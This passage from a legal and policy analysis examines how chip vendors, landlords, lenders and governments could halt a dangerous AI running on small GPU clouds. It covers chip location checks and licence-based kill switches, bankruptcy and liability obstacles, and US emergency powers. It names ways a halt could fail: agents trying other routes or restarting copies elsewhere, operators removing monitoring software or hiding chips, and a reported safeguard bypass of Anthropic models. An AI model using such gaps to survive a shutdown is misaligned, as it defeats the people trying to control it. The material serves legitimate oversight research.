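Nvidia has also built an optional location check, which it planned to offer first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

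Both tools could support a halt that somebody else enforces. Location checks could supply the addresses that Nvidia's sales records lack, and the monitoring software could show whether a cluster had stopped computing. But an operator can remove optional software, and the operators most likely to defy a halt are the least likely to install it. Nvidia could make monitoring a condition of its financial guarantees, although few small operators receive them.

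### The US chip-security bills

Congress may require location checks for some chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

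The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to one year to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location signal, but regular inspections might also be enough. Rehman objects that an operator could hide chips before an expected inspection. In mid-November, negotiators were still working on the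 defense bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Even if the committee's version becomes law, it will do little to help halt small clouds, because it is meant to locate chips rather than disable them and would not cover chips that stay in the United States. It might help a government find small clouds abroad, where Nvidia's records are probably weakest.

### Chips that need a renewed license

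Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Aarne, Fist and Withers discussed licensing of this kind as a way to enforce export controls. Petrie has since produced a detailed circuit design, which Ansari summarizes. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to a licensing authority.
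2. The authority returns a license that includes the number and a digital signature. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old license.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each computation reduces the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip blocks circuits it needs and begins to produce errors.

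Petrie would repeat this mechanism thousands of times across the chip so that an attacker could not defeat it by disabling one part. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand copies would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues have also proposed putting the controls in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could erase its secret keys, or permanently disable the chip, if someone opened the enclosure. The research organization RAND describes another scheme, in which a GPU without a valid license would fall to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features after the customer pays.

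The length of each license would determine how quickly a halt took effect. Suppose the example operator's GPUs need a new license every 30 days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the authority stopped renewing, about 68 of the 2,048 GPUs would stop each day. A training run that needed all of them would fail on the first day, but a small model could keep running on the remaining servers for most of the month. With daily licenses, the whole cluster would stop within 24 hours, but a one-day failure at the licensing authority would also stop every cluster that used the system.

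Nobody can buy such a chip yet. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gives remote disablement the same technical rating but calls it politically "speculative", because many countries would refuse to let a foreign authority control their chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms. The new chips would then need about four more years to become sufficiently widespread. If a serious effort began at the end of 2026, renewable licenses could therefore become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

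The example operator's H100s would be unaffected, with two possible exceptions, because nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The H100 also has counters that track how much computing it does, and new firmware might use them to enforce a limit. Both methods would need the operator's cooperation or a law requiring it, and Ansari considers the existing counters the easiest option to defeat.

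Small clouds would be easier to control than a hostile government. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid rules to look for software flaws, which chip designers can largely prevent with methods they already use. Physically altering thousands of chips would cost too much for most neoclouds.

### The security objection

Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI clouds, so a flaw in the switch could endanger people. Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the government's access also undermined users' confidence.

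The argument is very persuasive against a secret switch that one company or government controls, but less so against a public licensing system limited to data-center chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, which would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the system. The risks would also be somewhat different. Someone who stole the key that signs licenses could keep chips running during a halt, but an attacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to block renewals, perhaps by attacking the licensing authority's servers.

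Nvidia already accepts a mild version of the second risk, because customers' virtual GPUs would slow down if its cloud license servers failed for long enough. A seven-day grace period protects customers from short failures and attacks, but it would also give an operator a week of full-speed computing after Nvidia tried to stop it.

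## Liability, bankruptcy and the incentive not to act

Even if an upstream firm has an arguable right to stop the example operator, it may decide not to. The operator could ask a judge to reverse the shutdown, sue for its losses or file for bankruptcy. The firm would often lose income too, whatever the courts decided.

### Orders to restore service

An American judge deciding whether to order a landlord to restore power during a lawsuit usually considers whether the operator is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm (harm that money could not repair), which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and where the public interest lies. Operators often struggle to prove irreparable harm, because lost sales are easy to count and repay.

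In a case under Washington State law, a Bitcoin miner accused its colocation company of removing more than 1,000 of its machines, but the court denied an injunction because it saw only possible economic injury, according to internetcases' *Bitcoin miner denied injunction against colocation service provider accused of removing rigs*. A federal judge in Michigan refused to order a landlord to restore another miner's electricity, partly because the miner had not explained the damage to its reputation, according to Law360's *Judge Denies Bid To Restore Electricity To Crypto Miner*. Rhodium and the owner of the machines at Mawson's site did win emergency orders, so the outcome of such requests is hard to predict.

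A neocloud might have a better case than a miner because its customers could switch providers during an outage and never return. Judges sometimes treat such lasting damage, or the likely collapse of a business, as irreparable.

Judges may be reluctant to reverse a shutdown that a company carried out for safety reasons. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. It called the suspension a "last resort" to keep Parler from harboring plans for violence (Los Angeles Times, *Judge says Amazon won't have to restore Parler web service*, 2021). Parler sued, alleging breach of contract, an antitrust conspiracy and interference with its business (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to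 restore the service, though she did not dismiss Parler's claims.

A judge can act within a day in an urgent case, but Parler waited ten days for that ruling and Rhodium waited eight for its hearing. If a halt needed to last only three days, a landlord would probably worry more about a later claim for damages than about an order to restore power.

### What a wrongful shutdown can cost

A landlord that wrongly locks up an operator's equipment may commit conversion (treating someone else's property as its own) as well as breach its contract. Hosting Source, which housed machines for the Bitcoin miner Block Mining, locked its doors just before a scheduled cut in mining rewards. A federal judge held Hosting Source liable for withholding the machines and diverting their earnings to itself, according to McDermott Will & Schulte, the law firm that represented Block Mining.

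A lender that takes servers without a valid default risks a similar claim. The UCC also lets the borrower recover its actual losses, including the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. The example operator earns about $1.95 million a month from its 1,024 financed GPUs, so even a few weeks of wrongful possession would be expensive.

Lenders can also get into trouble for using a right that the contract gives them. In 1982 the bank Irving Trust refused, without warning, to advance $800,000 to K.M.C., a grocery company with a $3.5 million credit line. K.M.C. collapsed, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld a $7.5 million verdict against the bank for failing to act in good faith. In a similar case in 1990, another appeals court ruled that a bank may enforce the terms it negotiated even if that hurts the borrower, and many courts have preferred that approach. A lender with a clearly written right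 to call its loan would therefore be fairly safe, but one that relied on a vague clause letting it call the loan when it feels insecure would have to defend its motives.

The operator's customers might sue too. Most have no contract with the landlord or lender, so their best claims would concern their data. TechRadar's *Public TV channel sues Iron Mountain data center* (2026) reports that a television station, Nine PBS, had about 50 terabytes of its archive left in a Denver data center when its cloud-storage provider went out of business. The landlord, Iron Mountain, argued that handing over another company's hardware would breach its contracts and expose other customers' data. A judge ruled that Nine PBS owned the material and ordered Iron Mountain to help retrieve it within 30 days.

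Customers can sometimes get a court to keep a service running for a while. In 2014 a customer of Bitcasa, which sold cloud storage on servers it rented from others, won a temporary order that stopped the company from ending its unlimited plan. Judge William Alsup then granted part of the longer-lasting injunction the customer wanted. A three-day halt that left every disk intact would give customers much less to complain about than losing their files.

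### The automatic stay

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay immediately halts most actions against the company and its property. The stay needs no decision from a judge and binds even creditors who have not heard about the filing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022). It stops creditors from collecting debts from before the filing, enforcing claims on collateral and taking control of the company's property. An operator that expected a lockout could file first, within hours if its lawyers had the papers ready.

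A company that files for Chapter 11 can keep operating. NFN8, a small Bitcoin miner with obligations to more than 250 equipment lessors, filed in February 2026 after a fire halved its capacity. It borrowed $2.75 million to fund its operations while it looked for a buyer, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire Cuts Capacity* (2026). During that time, a lessor would normally have needed the court's permission to take back its machines.

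Some neoclouds may already be in bankruptcy when an emergency begins. CRE Daily reports that most are young companies funded by venture capital, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about how much neoclouds have borrowed.

A creditor can ask the bankruptcy court to lift the stay "for cause", for example because the stay hurts the creditor more than lifting it would hurt the debtor. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts rarely lift it to let a landlord evict a tenant. A GPU lender could argue that its collateral is losing value. If the $36 million to $41 million cost of the financed half of the cluster is spread over four to six years, the chips lose between $500,000 and $850,000 of value a month. But the court could order the operator to compensate the lender for that loss, and the GPUs would keep running.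 A creditor that knowingly ignores the stay risks being held in contempt and having to pay for the damage.

A lender is in a better position if it acts before the operator files for bankruptcy. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not break the rule against taking control of a debtor's property merely by keeping cars it had impounded before their owners went bankrupt. A lender that had already removed 128 servers might therefore be able to hold them for a time, although the operator could ask the court to order their return.

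Which company files also matters, because the stay generally protects only the company in bankruptcy. If the operator filed but the special-purpose company did not, the lender might still be able to act against the special-purpose company's GPUs. The operator would probably reply that its right to use those GPUs is its own property. It could make the same argument more confidently against the lessor of the other 1,024 GPUs.

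### Contracts that end on bankruptcy

Many contracts, including Equinix's terms, let one side withdraw if the other becomes insolvent. US law makes most of these clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case begins, because a company could hardly reorganize if all its suppliers left at once. A lender still doesn't have to lend more money.

Even a company with a valid exception has to ask the court before using it. The power company Mirant filed for bankruptcy on July 14, 2003. Sixteen days later the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that had bought an option on Mirant's electricity, declared their contract over and demanded a termination payment of about $1.1 million. The bankruptcy court made Bonneville withdraw its termination and refused to lift the stay, because keeping the contract would do Bonneville no harm. *In the Matter Of* (DeMoss, 2006), a federal appeals court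 ruling, agreed with the lower courts that Bonneville had breached the stay. Although Bonneville was a government agency, it was acting as a buyer of electricity rather than a regulator.

Nvidia's position might be slightly stronger than a landlord's. A customer generally can't transfer a software license without the owner's consent, so some appeals courts have held that a bankrupt company can't keep one if the owner objects. Other courts, including the one that decided Mirant's case, ask whether the company is actually transferring the license. Under either approach, Nvidia should get the stay lifted before ending the license.

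### Celsius and Core Scientific

Celsius Mining, part of a failed cryptocurrency lender, had more than 37,000 Bitcoin-mining machines in data centers run by Core Scientific. After Celsius filed for bankruptcy on July 13, 2022, it refused to pay the power charges Core was adding to its bills, and Core threatened to end the contract. In September, Celsius asked the court to hold Core in contempt for breaching the bankruptcy stay, according to The Block's *Celsius Mining claims hosting provider Core Scientific violated bankruptcy terms*. Celsius also complained that Core was supplying only 21.5 of the 79.4 megawatts it had promised.

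Core said in October that it would ask for permission to end its contract with Celsius, according to The Block's *Core Scientific wants Celsius to pay its mining bills amid bankruptcy process*. It kept the machines on in the meantime. By the end of November, Celsius owed about $7.8 million for power, and hosting the machines was costing Core another $28,840 a day, according to filings summarized by ElevenFlo.

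Core's position improved when it filed for bankruptcy itself on December 21. A bankrupt company may reject a contract that is bad for it, so that it stops performing and the other side is left with a claim for damages. Core asked to reject the Celsius contracts on December 28 and shut off the machines on January 3. CryptoNewz's *Core Scientific to Shut Down Celsius Crypto Mining Equipment* (2023) reports that Judge David Jones found no breach of Celsius's stay. Celsius had objected to the rush but agreed to the shutdown as long as it could stop paying.

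Core hosted a customer that disputed its bills for almost six months, then switched off the machines six days after asking to reject the contracts. The lawsuits continued until September 2023, when Celsius agreed to pay $14 million and drop its claims over the hosting contracts. In return, Core dropped its own claims and sold Celsius an unfinished data center in Texas, according to Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2023).

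Few landlords could repeat this in an emergency, since a solvent company can't reject its contracts. Rejection would also work poorly against CoreWeave, because a tenant with a true lease can normally stay for the rest of its term even if a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease. The example operator has only a license, so it probably wouldn't have this protection.

### Why a public order is stronger

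The stay leaves governments much freer than private creditors. It does not block an action by a "governmental unit" to enforce its "police and regulatory power" (statute quoted in Buchanan's *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code*). The exception covers both acts that control the debtor's property and the enforcement of court orders other than orders to pay money.

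An older Justice Department manual, *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*, describes two overlapping tests that courts apply. Courts ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own finances, and whether it is carrying out public policy or settling private rights. The harm does not have to be imminent. In one of the manual's examples, a court upheld the US aviation regulator's decision to revoke the operating certificate that a bankrupt airline needed to fly.

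An order to shut down a cluster because it endangers the public should pass both tests, but a demand for money might not. Gatti (2024) describes this as the general dividing line. In November 2024, a Pennsylvania bankruptcy court refused to apply the exception to a fine against an oil and gas company because the fine was compensation for a past wrong, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

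A landlord that reads a government warning and cuts the power on its own initiative is a private creditor, so the exception does not protect it. If a regulator orders the operator to stop and directs the landlord to enforce the order, the landlord can argue that it is carrying out the regulator's action. That argument is much stronger if the order names the landlord.

A bankruptcy judge may still have some power to block a regulator. The Justice Department manual describes a case in which the stay did not apply to a commodities regulator, but the judge stopped its action anyway because the cost and distraction would interfere with the debtors' reorganization and the judge thought they were unlikely to repeat the conduct. Those reasons would carry little weight while a dangerous AI was running.

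### Aircraft lenders and British rules

Companies that finance aircraft have a right that GPU lenders lack. Under U.S. Code's *§ 1110. Aircraft equipment and vessels*, a bankrupt airline generally has 60 days to promise to meet its obligations and to fix earlier defaults. If it does not, the lender or lessor may take the aircraft, and the court cannot prevent it. The airline must therefore decide quickly whether each aircraft is worth its cost (Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable, 2025). The rule also covers some ships, but under its official notes, courts should read it narrowly, so a GPU lender could not claim it without a new law.

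Even aircraft lessors may need a judge's help. After Silver Airways and Seaborne Airlines filed for bankruptcy at the end of 2024, some lessors took back their planes when the 60 days ended, while the airline was still flying. They had to go to court because the airline refused to cooperate, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A similar right over GPUs might make loans cheaper for neoclouds, but it would not help in an emergency that lasted less than two months.

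Britain also restricts suppliers and landlords. Since 2020, the law has barred most suppliers of goods and services from ending a contract on the grounds that the customer has entered an insolvency procedure or breached the contract before entering it. They can still end the contract if the customer fails to pay for later supplies, or if a court agrees that continuing would cause them hardship. In administration, the main British procedure for rescuing a company, a landlord needs permission from the administrator or the court to take back the premises, and lenders and equipment lessors need the same permission to take the servers.

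British regulators may also need a court's permission to act against a company in administration. In 2000 the Court of Appeal held that the Environment Agency could not prosecute such a company, a waste business, without the court's consent, although it then gave that consent. A regulator that could issue a shutdown notice without starting a court case might not need consent, but it would be safer for the law creating that power to say whether it does.

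### Who loses money in a halt

A short halt would cost the example operator's lender very little. The special-purpose company earns about $65,000 a day and has about $560,000 left each month after running costs and loan payments. It could lose eight days of revenue in a month and still pay the lender in full. In a longer halt, the lender would depend on reserves, the owners' cash or collateral that nobody could use until the halt ended.

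A guarantor's exposure depends on what it promised. In the GB300 example, Nvidia guaranteed a price of about 55% of the market price. At the same ratio, Nvidia would owe the example operator about $71,000 for each day that all the GPUs were available but had no customers. It might owe nothing for GPUs that a halt had switched off. Guaranteeing the rent is riskier for the guarantor, because the tenant may still owe rent when it has no income.

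A landlord that halts a tenant risks losing the tenant as well as a few days' fees. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-center lawyer quoted in Bisnow's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives*, calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0", after a coworking company that went bankrupt, because their leases last much longer than their customers' contracts. Customers on short contracts could leave after a halt, and the tenant might then fail.

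Some landlords, however, would be glad to get their space back. Core expected to earn about $2 million a month by using Celsius's space for other customers or its own machines, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius’ Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients*. A landlord with a tenant on a cheap old contract could be too eager to believe that the tenant was dangerous, so the threat of a lawsuit is a somewhat useful check.

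### A landlord's expected costs

Suppose officials informally ask the example operator's landlord to cut its power for three days. All the figures in this comparison are invented. The operator pays $500,000 a month for space and power, and the outage entitles it to a full month's credit. If the landlord has no legal immunity, the operator has a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit that costs the landlord $2 million. Immunity reduces that chance to 5%, because the operator might still prove bad faith. There is also a 20% chance that the operator leaves, which would cost the landlord $1 million.

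If the landlord refuses, there is a 5% chance that the AI causes serious harm. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that the landlord has to pay $80 million toward the damage.

| Expected cost | Cut power without immunity | Cut power with immunity | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to the operator | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Operator's lawsuit | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Losing the tenant | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
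| Liability for harm | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,700,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |

Even with immunity, refusing to cut the power is the landlord's cheapest option. If the government also paid for the credit, cutting the power would cost $300,000 and become the cheapest option instead. A higher chance of liability for refusing could also make cutting the power cheaper. With immunity but no payment, the two options would cost the same if that chance rose from 10% to 20%.

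If the harm would cost $1 billion in total, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of $50 million, about 30 times what the landlord would lose by acting without immunity. Most of the $50 million would fall on people with no connection to the data center, so the landlord has little financial reason to consider it.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to act

Landlords might feel safer cutting off dangerous customers together, since none would lose business to a more relaxed rival. But US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can be especially harsh on group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. A victim that wins can recover three times its losses and may collect the whole amount from any one participant. If landlords jointly stopped 100 operators like the example for three days, the operators would lose about $39 million in sales.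 If a court counted all of that as damages, the landlords could owe about $117 million.

A good motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and it held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In 1978 it rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause of a few days that did not raise prices or win the landlords any business, but the landlords' lawyers could not promise that.

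A landlord that decides alone is much safer than one that agrees with its competitors to act. Several landlords can make the same decision after the same public warning without agreeing to it among themselves. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that Parler alleged Amazon had cut it off to favor Twitter, but the judge found little evidence of a conspiracy. A binding government order would protect landlords better still, because each would be obeying the government rather than keeping a promise to its competitors.

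### Pressure to act

Refusing could be riskier than the comparison suggests. A landlord generally has no duty to stop its tenant from harming strangers, but a court may find one if the landlord knew about a specific danger and could easily have ended it. A written warning that named the tenant would make it hard for the landlord to claim it didn't know. The damage from a serious AI incident could also far exceed $80 million, and a landlord might not want to risk being held liable for part of it.

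Insurers could add to the pressure on landlords to act. They could exclude harm caused by AI from a landlord's policy, or cover it only if the landlord's contracts let it suspend a tenant in an emergency. If the tenant's lender required the landlord to carry such insurance, the lender would be supporting a power to halt its own borrower. But insurers could just as easily refuse to pay for a wrongful shutdown, which would discourage the landlord from suspending a tenant.

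Amazon's treatment of Parler is the best evidence that reputation can matter more than one customer's fees. Amazon acted within days, without a government order, and accepted the risk of a lawsuit. But it had already seen violent posts on Parler and complained about them, and a data-center landlord would rarely have such evidence. By the time of the ruling, Parler was also partly back online, with a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service.

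## Government powers to order a shutdown upstream

A binding government order would remove most of a landlord's reasons to refuse a halt, and it would often stay in force even if the operator went bankrupt. But a government needs legal authority to give an upstream firm such an order, and very few laws clearly grant it.

### Six places to stop an AI agent

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running AI agent. In a neocloud, different companies control them.

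| Where the halt happens | What can survive it | Who controls it in a neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already sent | The customer, or the model's developer |
| Connections to tools and online services | The agent's program, which may try another route | The customer |
| The server running the agent's program | Copies restarted elsewhere | The customer or the operator |
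| The servers running the model | The agent's program and its pending actions | The operator |
| The chips | Copies on other chips | The chip vendor, if the chips have suitable controls |
| The power supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | The landlord or the electric utility |

Upstream firms mostly control the last two places. Perez found no AI law in force that covers either of those places or the servers. Of the seven instruments that impose binding duties to stop, only three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, concern AI systems already running. The others mostly suspend a service or revoke permission to use it.

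Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For autonomous agents, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones 30 to 5. These counts depend partly on judgment, because Perez classified deepfake harms as legal gaps by convention. Landlords already have the technology to cut a tenant's power, so a law that let officials order them to do so could fill both kinds of gap.

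The survey covered only laws whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it left out general emergency powers. A government that needed to act quickly would probably try those first.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

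Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It still withdrew both models, even from Americans. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. The government never published the directive or stated its exact legal basis.

The directive worked quickly because one company controlled both models and chose to obey. A similar order would be much less useful against an upstream firm. Export controls cover sending a controlled item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, and a landlord that houses an American operator's servers does neither. Perez notes that export controls on chips govern who may acquire them, not whether they may run.

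Export controls give the government more influence over upstream firms once a violation has occurred. General Prohibition Ten bars companies from financing, storing, using or servicing a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If the Commerce Department told a lender and a landlord that a cluster contained smuggled chips, both would have to stop supporting it. But the rule wouldn't affect the example operator, which bought or leased its chips lawfully in the United States.

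A company that received such an order would have limited ability to challenge it in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

### General emergency powers in the United States

Several older American laws let the federal government act quickly in an emergency. Congress wrote none of them to stop computers.

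| Power | Who gives the order | What must happen first | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, usually through the Treasury | The President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Federal courts, usually after the order takes effect |
| Technology-supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department | The department finds an undue risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary | The company normally has 30 days to respond, and may sue later |
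| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The President | For wired networks, the President proclaims a war or threat of war | Federal courts, including claims for compensation |
| Defense Production Act | The President or a department acting for the President | The order must promote national defense | Federal courts |
| Emergency electricity orders | The Energy Secretary | Power runs short, or the President finds that the grid is under attack | A request for rehearing, then an appeals court |

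Economic sanctions come closest to upstream enforcement. When the Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, American landlords, lenders and vendors must all stop dealing with it, usually at once. In July 2025, for example, the Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to cybercriminals. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act shields firms from liability when they follow an order in good faith, which would remove one of a landlord's main worries.

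It would be hard to use this power against the example operator. The threat has to come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and an order to block property requires some foreign interest in it. A foreign customer's contract for GPU time might count as an interest, because the Treasury reads that term broadly. But if an American company lost control of its own model, the government would struggle to describe the threat as foreign. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that this covers model weights. Federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

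The technology-supply-chain rules allow the Commerce Department to ban or limit deals involving technology from companies controlled by China, Russia or another foreign adversary. The rules could cover a Chinese model running on the example cluster, but the process is slow. The department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, after a long investigation, but let Kaspersky keep sending updates to American customers until late September. Customers could keep using copies they had already installed.

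Section 706 would let the President close any "facility or station for wire communication" during a war or threat of war. That description fits the room where telecom cables enter a data center better than it fits a GPU server. Closing the room would cut off the operator's customers but leave the GPUs running. The President can act against radio stations in a wider range of emergencies, but that power is little help with a data center that uses cables.

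The Defense Production Act could support a more direct order. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or using particular facilities. Ordering a landlord to stop supplying power to AI clusters would arguably fall within that language. The Act also protects anyone who obeys an order against claims for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

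Such an order would fit the Act's purpose less well. Allocation normally means moving scarce things to a more important use. In April 2020, FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used the Act to block mask exports it had not approved, so that more masks would be available to Americans. A government that switched off GPUs because they were dangerous would not be allocating them to anyone. It might have a better argument if it took computing time from ordinary customers and gave it to people defending against the AI. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

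Another part of the Act could help with the antitrust problem by letting competitors make a voluntary agreement, with government approval, to act together in an emergency. The Act then gives them a defense against antitrust claims and some breach-of-contract claims. Landlords would have to prepare the agreement well in advance. FEMA completed its first pandemic agreement in August 2020, five months after the President declared an emergency.

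A court might reject an order that relied on too broad a reading of any of these laws. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A three-day halt would end long before such a ruling, but landlords that expected the government to lose might refuse to comply.

### Governors and search warrants

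State governors may have the most suitable general powers. In March 2020, many governors closed large numbers of businesses within days, without accusing them of wrongdoing. A broad AI halt would require the same thing. California's emergency law lists cyberterrorism as grounds for declaring an emergency, so a large AI-run cyberattack might qualify.

However, a governor's order applies only within the state, and the pandemic closures made some courts and legislatures more cautious about such orders. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that the governor had relied on for more than six months. Many states let data centers stay open during the pandemic because other essential services depended on them. A governor who closed them would have to decide which tenants could keep running.

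If an AI is committing crimes, police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers. A judge can also order a third party, such as a landlord, to give reasonable help. This can happen within hours, but each warrant covers particular places and requires evidence about them, so warrants would be a slow way to stop 200 operators that had done nothing wrong.

Seizures can also affect bystanders. In April 2009 the FBI took equipment from Core IP Networks, a data-center company in Dallas, during a fraud investigation. The company's chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their data. One of them asked a federal judge to order the return of its servers, but the judge refused.

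### Cutting off electricity

The Energy Secretary's usual emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is designed to keep electricity flowing. It covers temporary connections and the generation and delivery of power. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. Ordering a customer disconnected for reasons unrelated to the power supply would be a strange use of this law.

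Section 215A of the same Act is more promising. If the President finds that a cyberattack threatens the reliability of the grid, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The orders last up to 15 days, and the Secretary may extend them. They can bind owners, operators and users of critical electrical infrastructure, which might include a very large data center. The President could make this finding about an AI that was attacking the grid, but not about one that was designing a biological weapon.

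Texas has gone further in giving grid operators physical control over large customers. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut off certain large users when the grid operator has to order blackouts. It covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after 2025. The threshold is 25 times the power the example operator uses, but a building it shares with many other tenants could reach it.

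The Texas law's trigger is a shortage of electricity, so it would help in an AI emergency only if a shortage happened at the same time. Even then, the grid operator could tell some customers to switch to backup generators instead of shutting down, which would relieve the grid but keep their GPUs running. If lawmakers added an AI emergency as a second trigger, utilities could cut off supply using switches and communication lines that would already exist, though someone would still have to turn off the generators.

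### California's vetoed cluster rule

Two American proposals have dealt directly with shutting down AI. The first, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training, the model itself and any versions under their control. It would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the resources used by any customer with enough computing to train one of these models.

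This duty would have applied to cloud companies, but only very large ones. The bill's definition of a computing cluster required a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes between about 25,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations. The example operator has 2,048. A covered model also had to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The example operator's GPUs would need nearly four years to perform that many at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations.

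Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the bill's cluster rule. Even a lower threshold would not have covered colocation landlords, which house clusters but don't operate them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a particular account. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after an incident.

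A company would have to meet three tests before the Act applied to it.

| Test | The example operator | A neocloud as large as CoreWeave | A colocation landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Usually no, because customers choose and run the models | Usually no, for the same reason | No |
| Offers that system to others through an online service | Only if it sells access to a model as well as servers | Only if it sells access to a model as well as servers | No |
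| Earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, counting affiliated companies | No | Only if the money came from the AI system, so ordinary GPU rental probably wouldn't count | No |

The example operator's total income is about $48 million a year. It would need to rent out about 21,500 H100s all year to take in $500 million, and even that might not count as income from an AI system. Lenders and hardware lessors would fail the same tests as landlords. The Act would therefore be most useful when a large developer still controls the dangerous model, and much less useful against copies of an open model on small clouds.

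The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could probably extend them to more cloud companies, but would have to consider the burden on small businesses. Using a rule to cover landlords, which run no AI, would risk a lawsuit.

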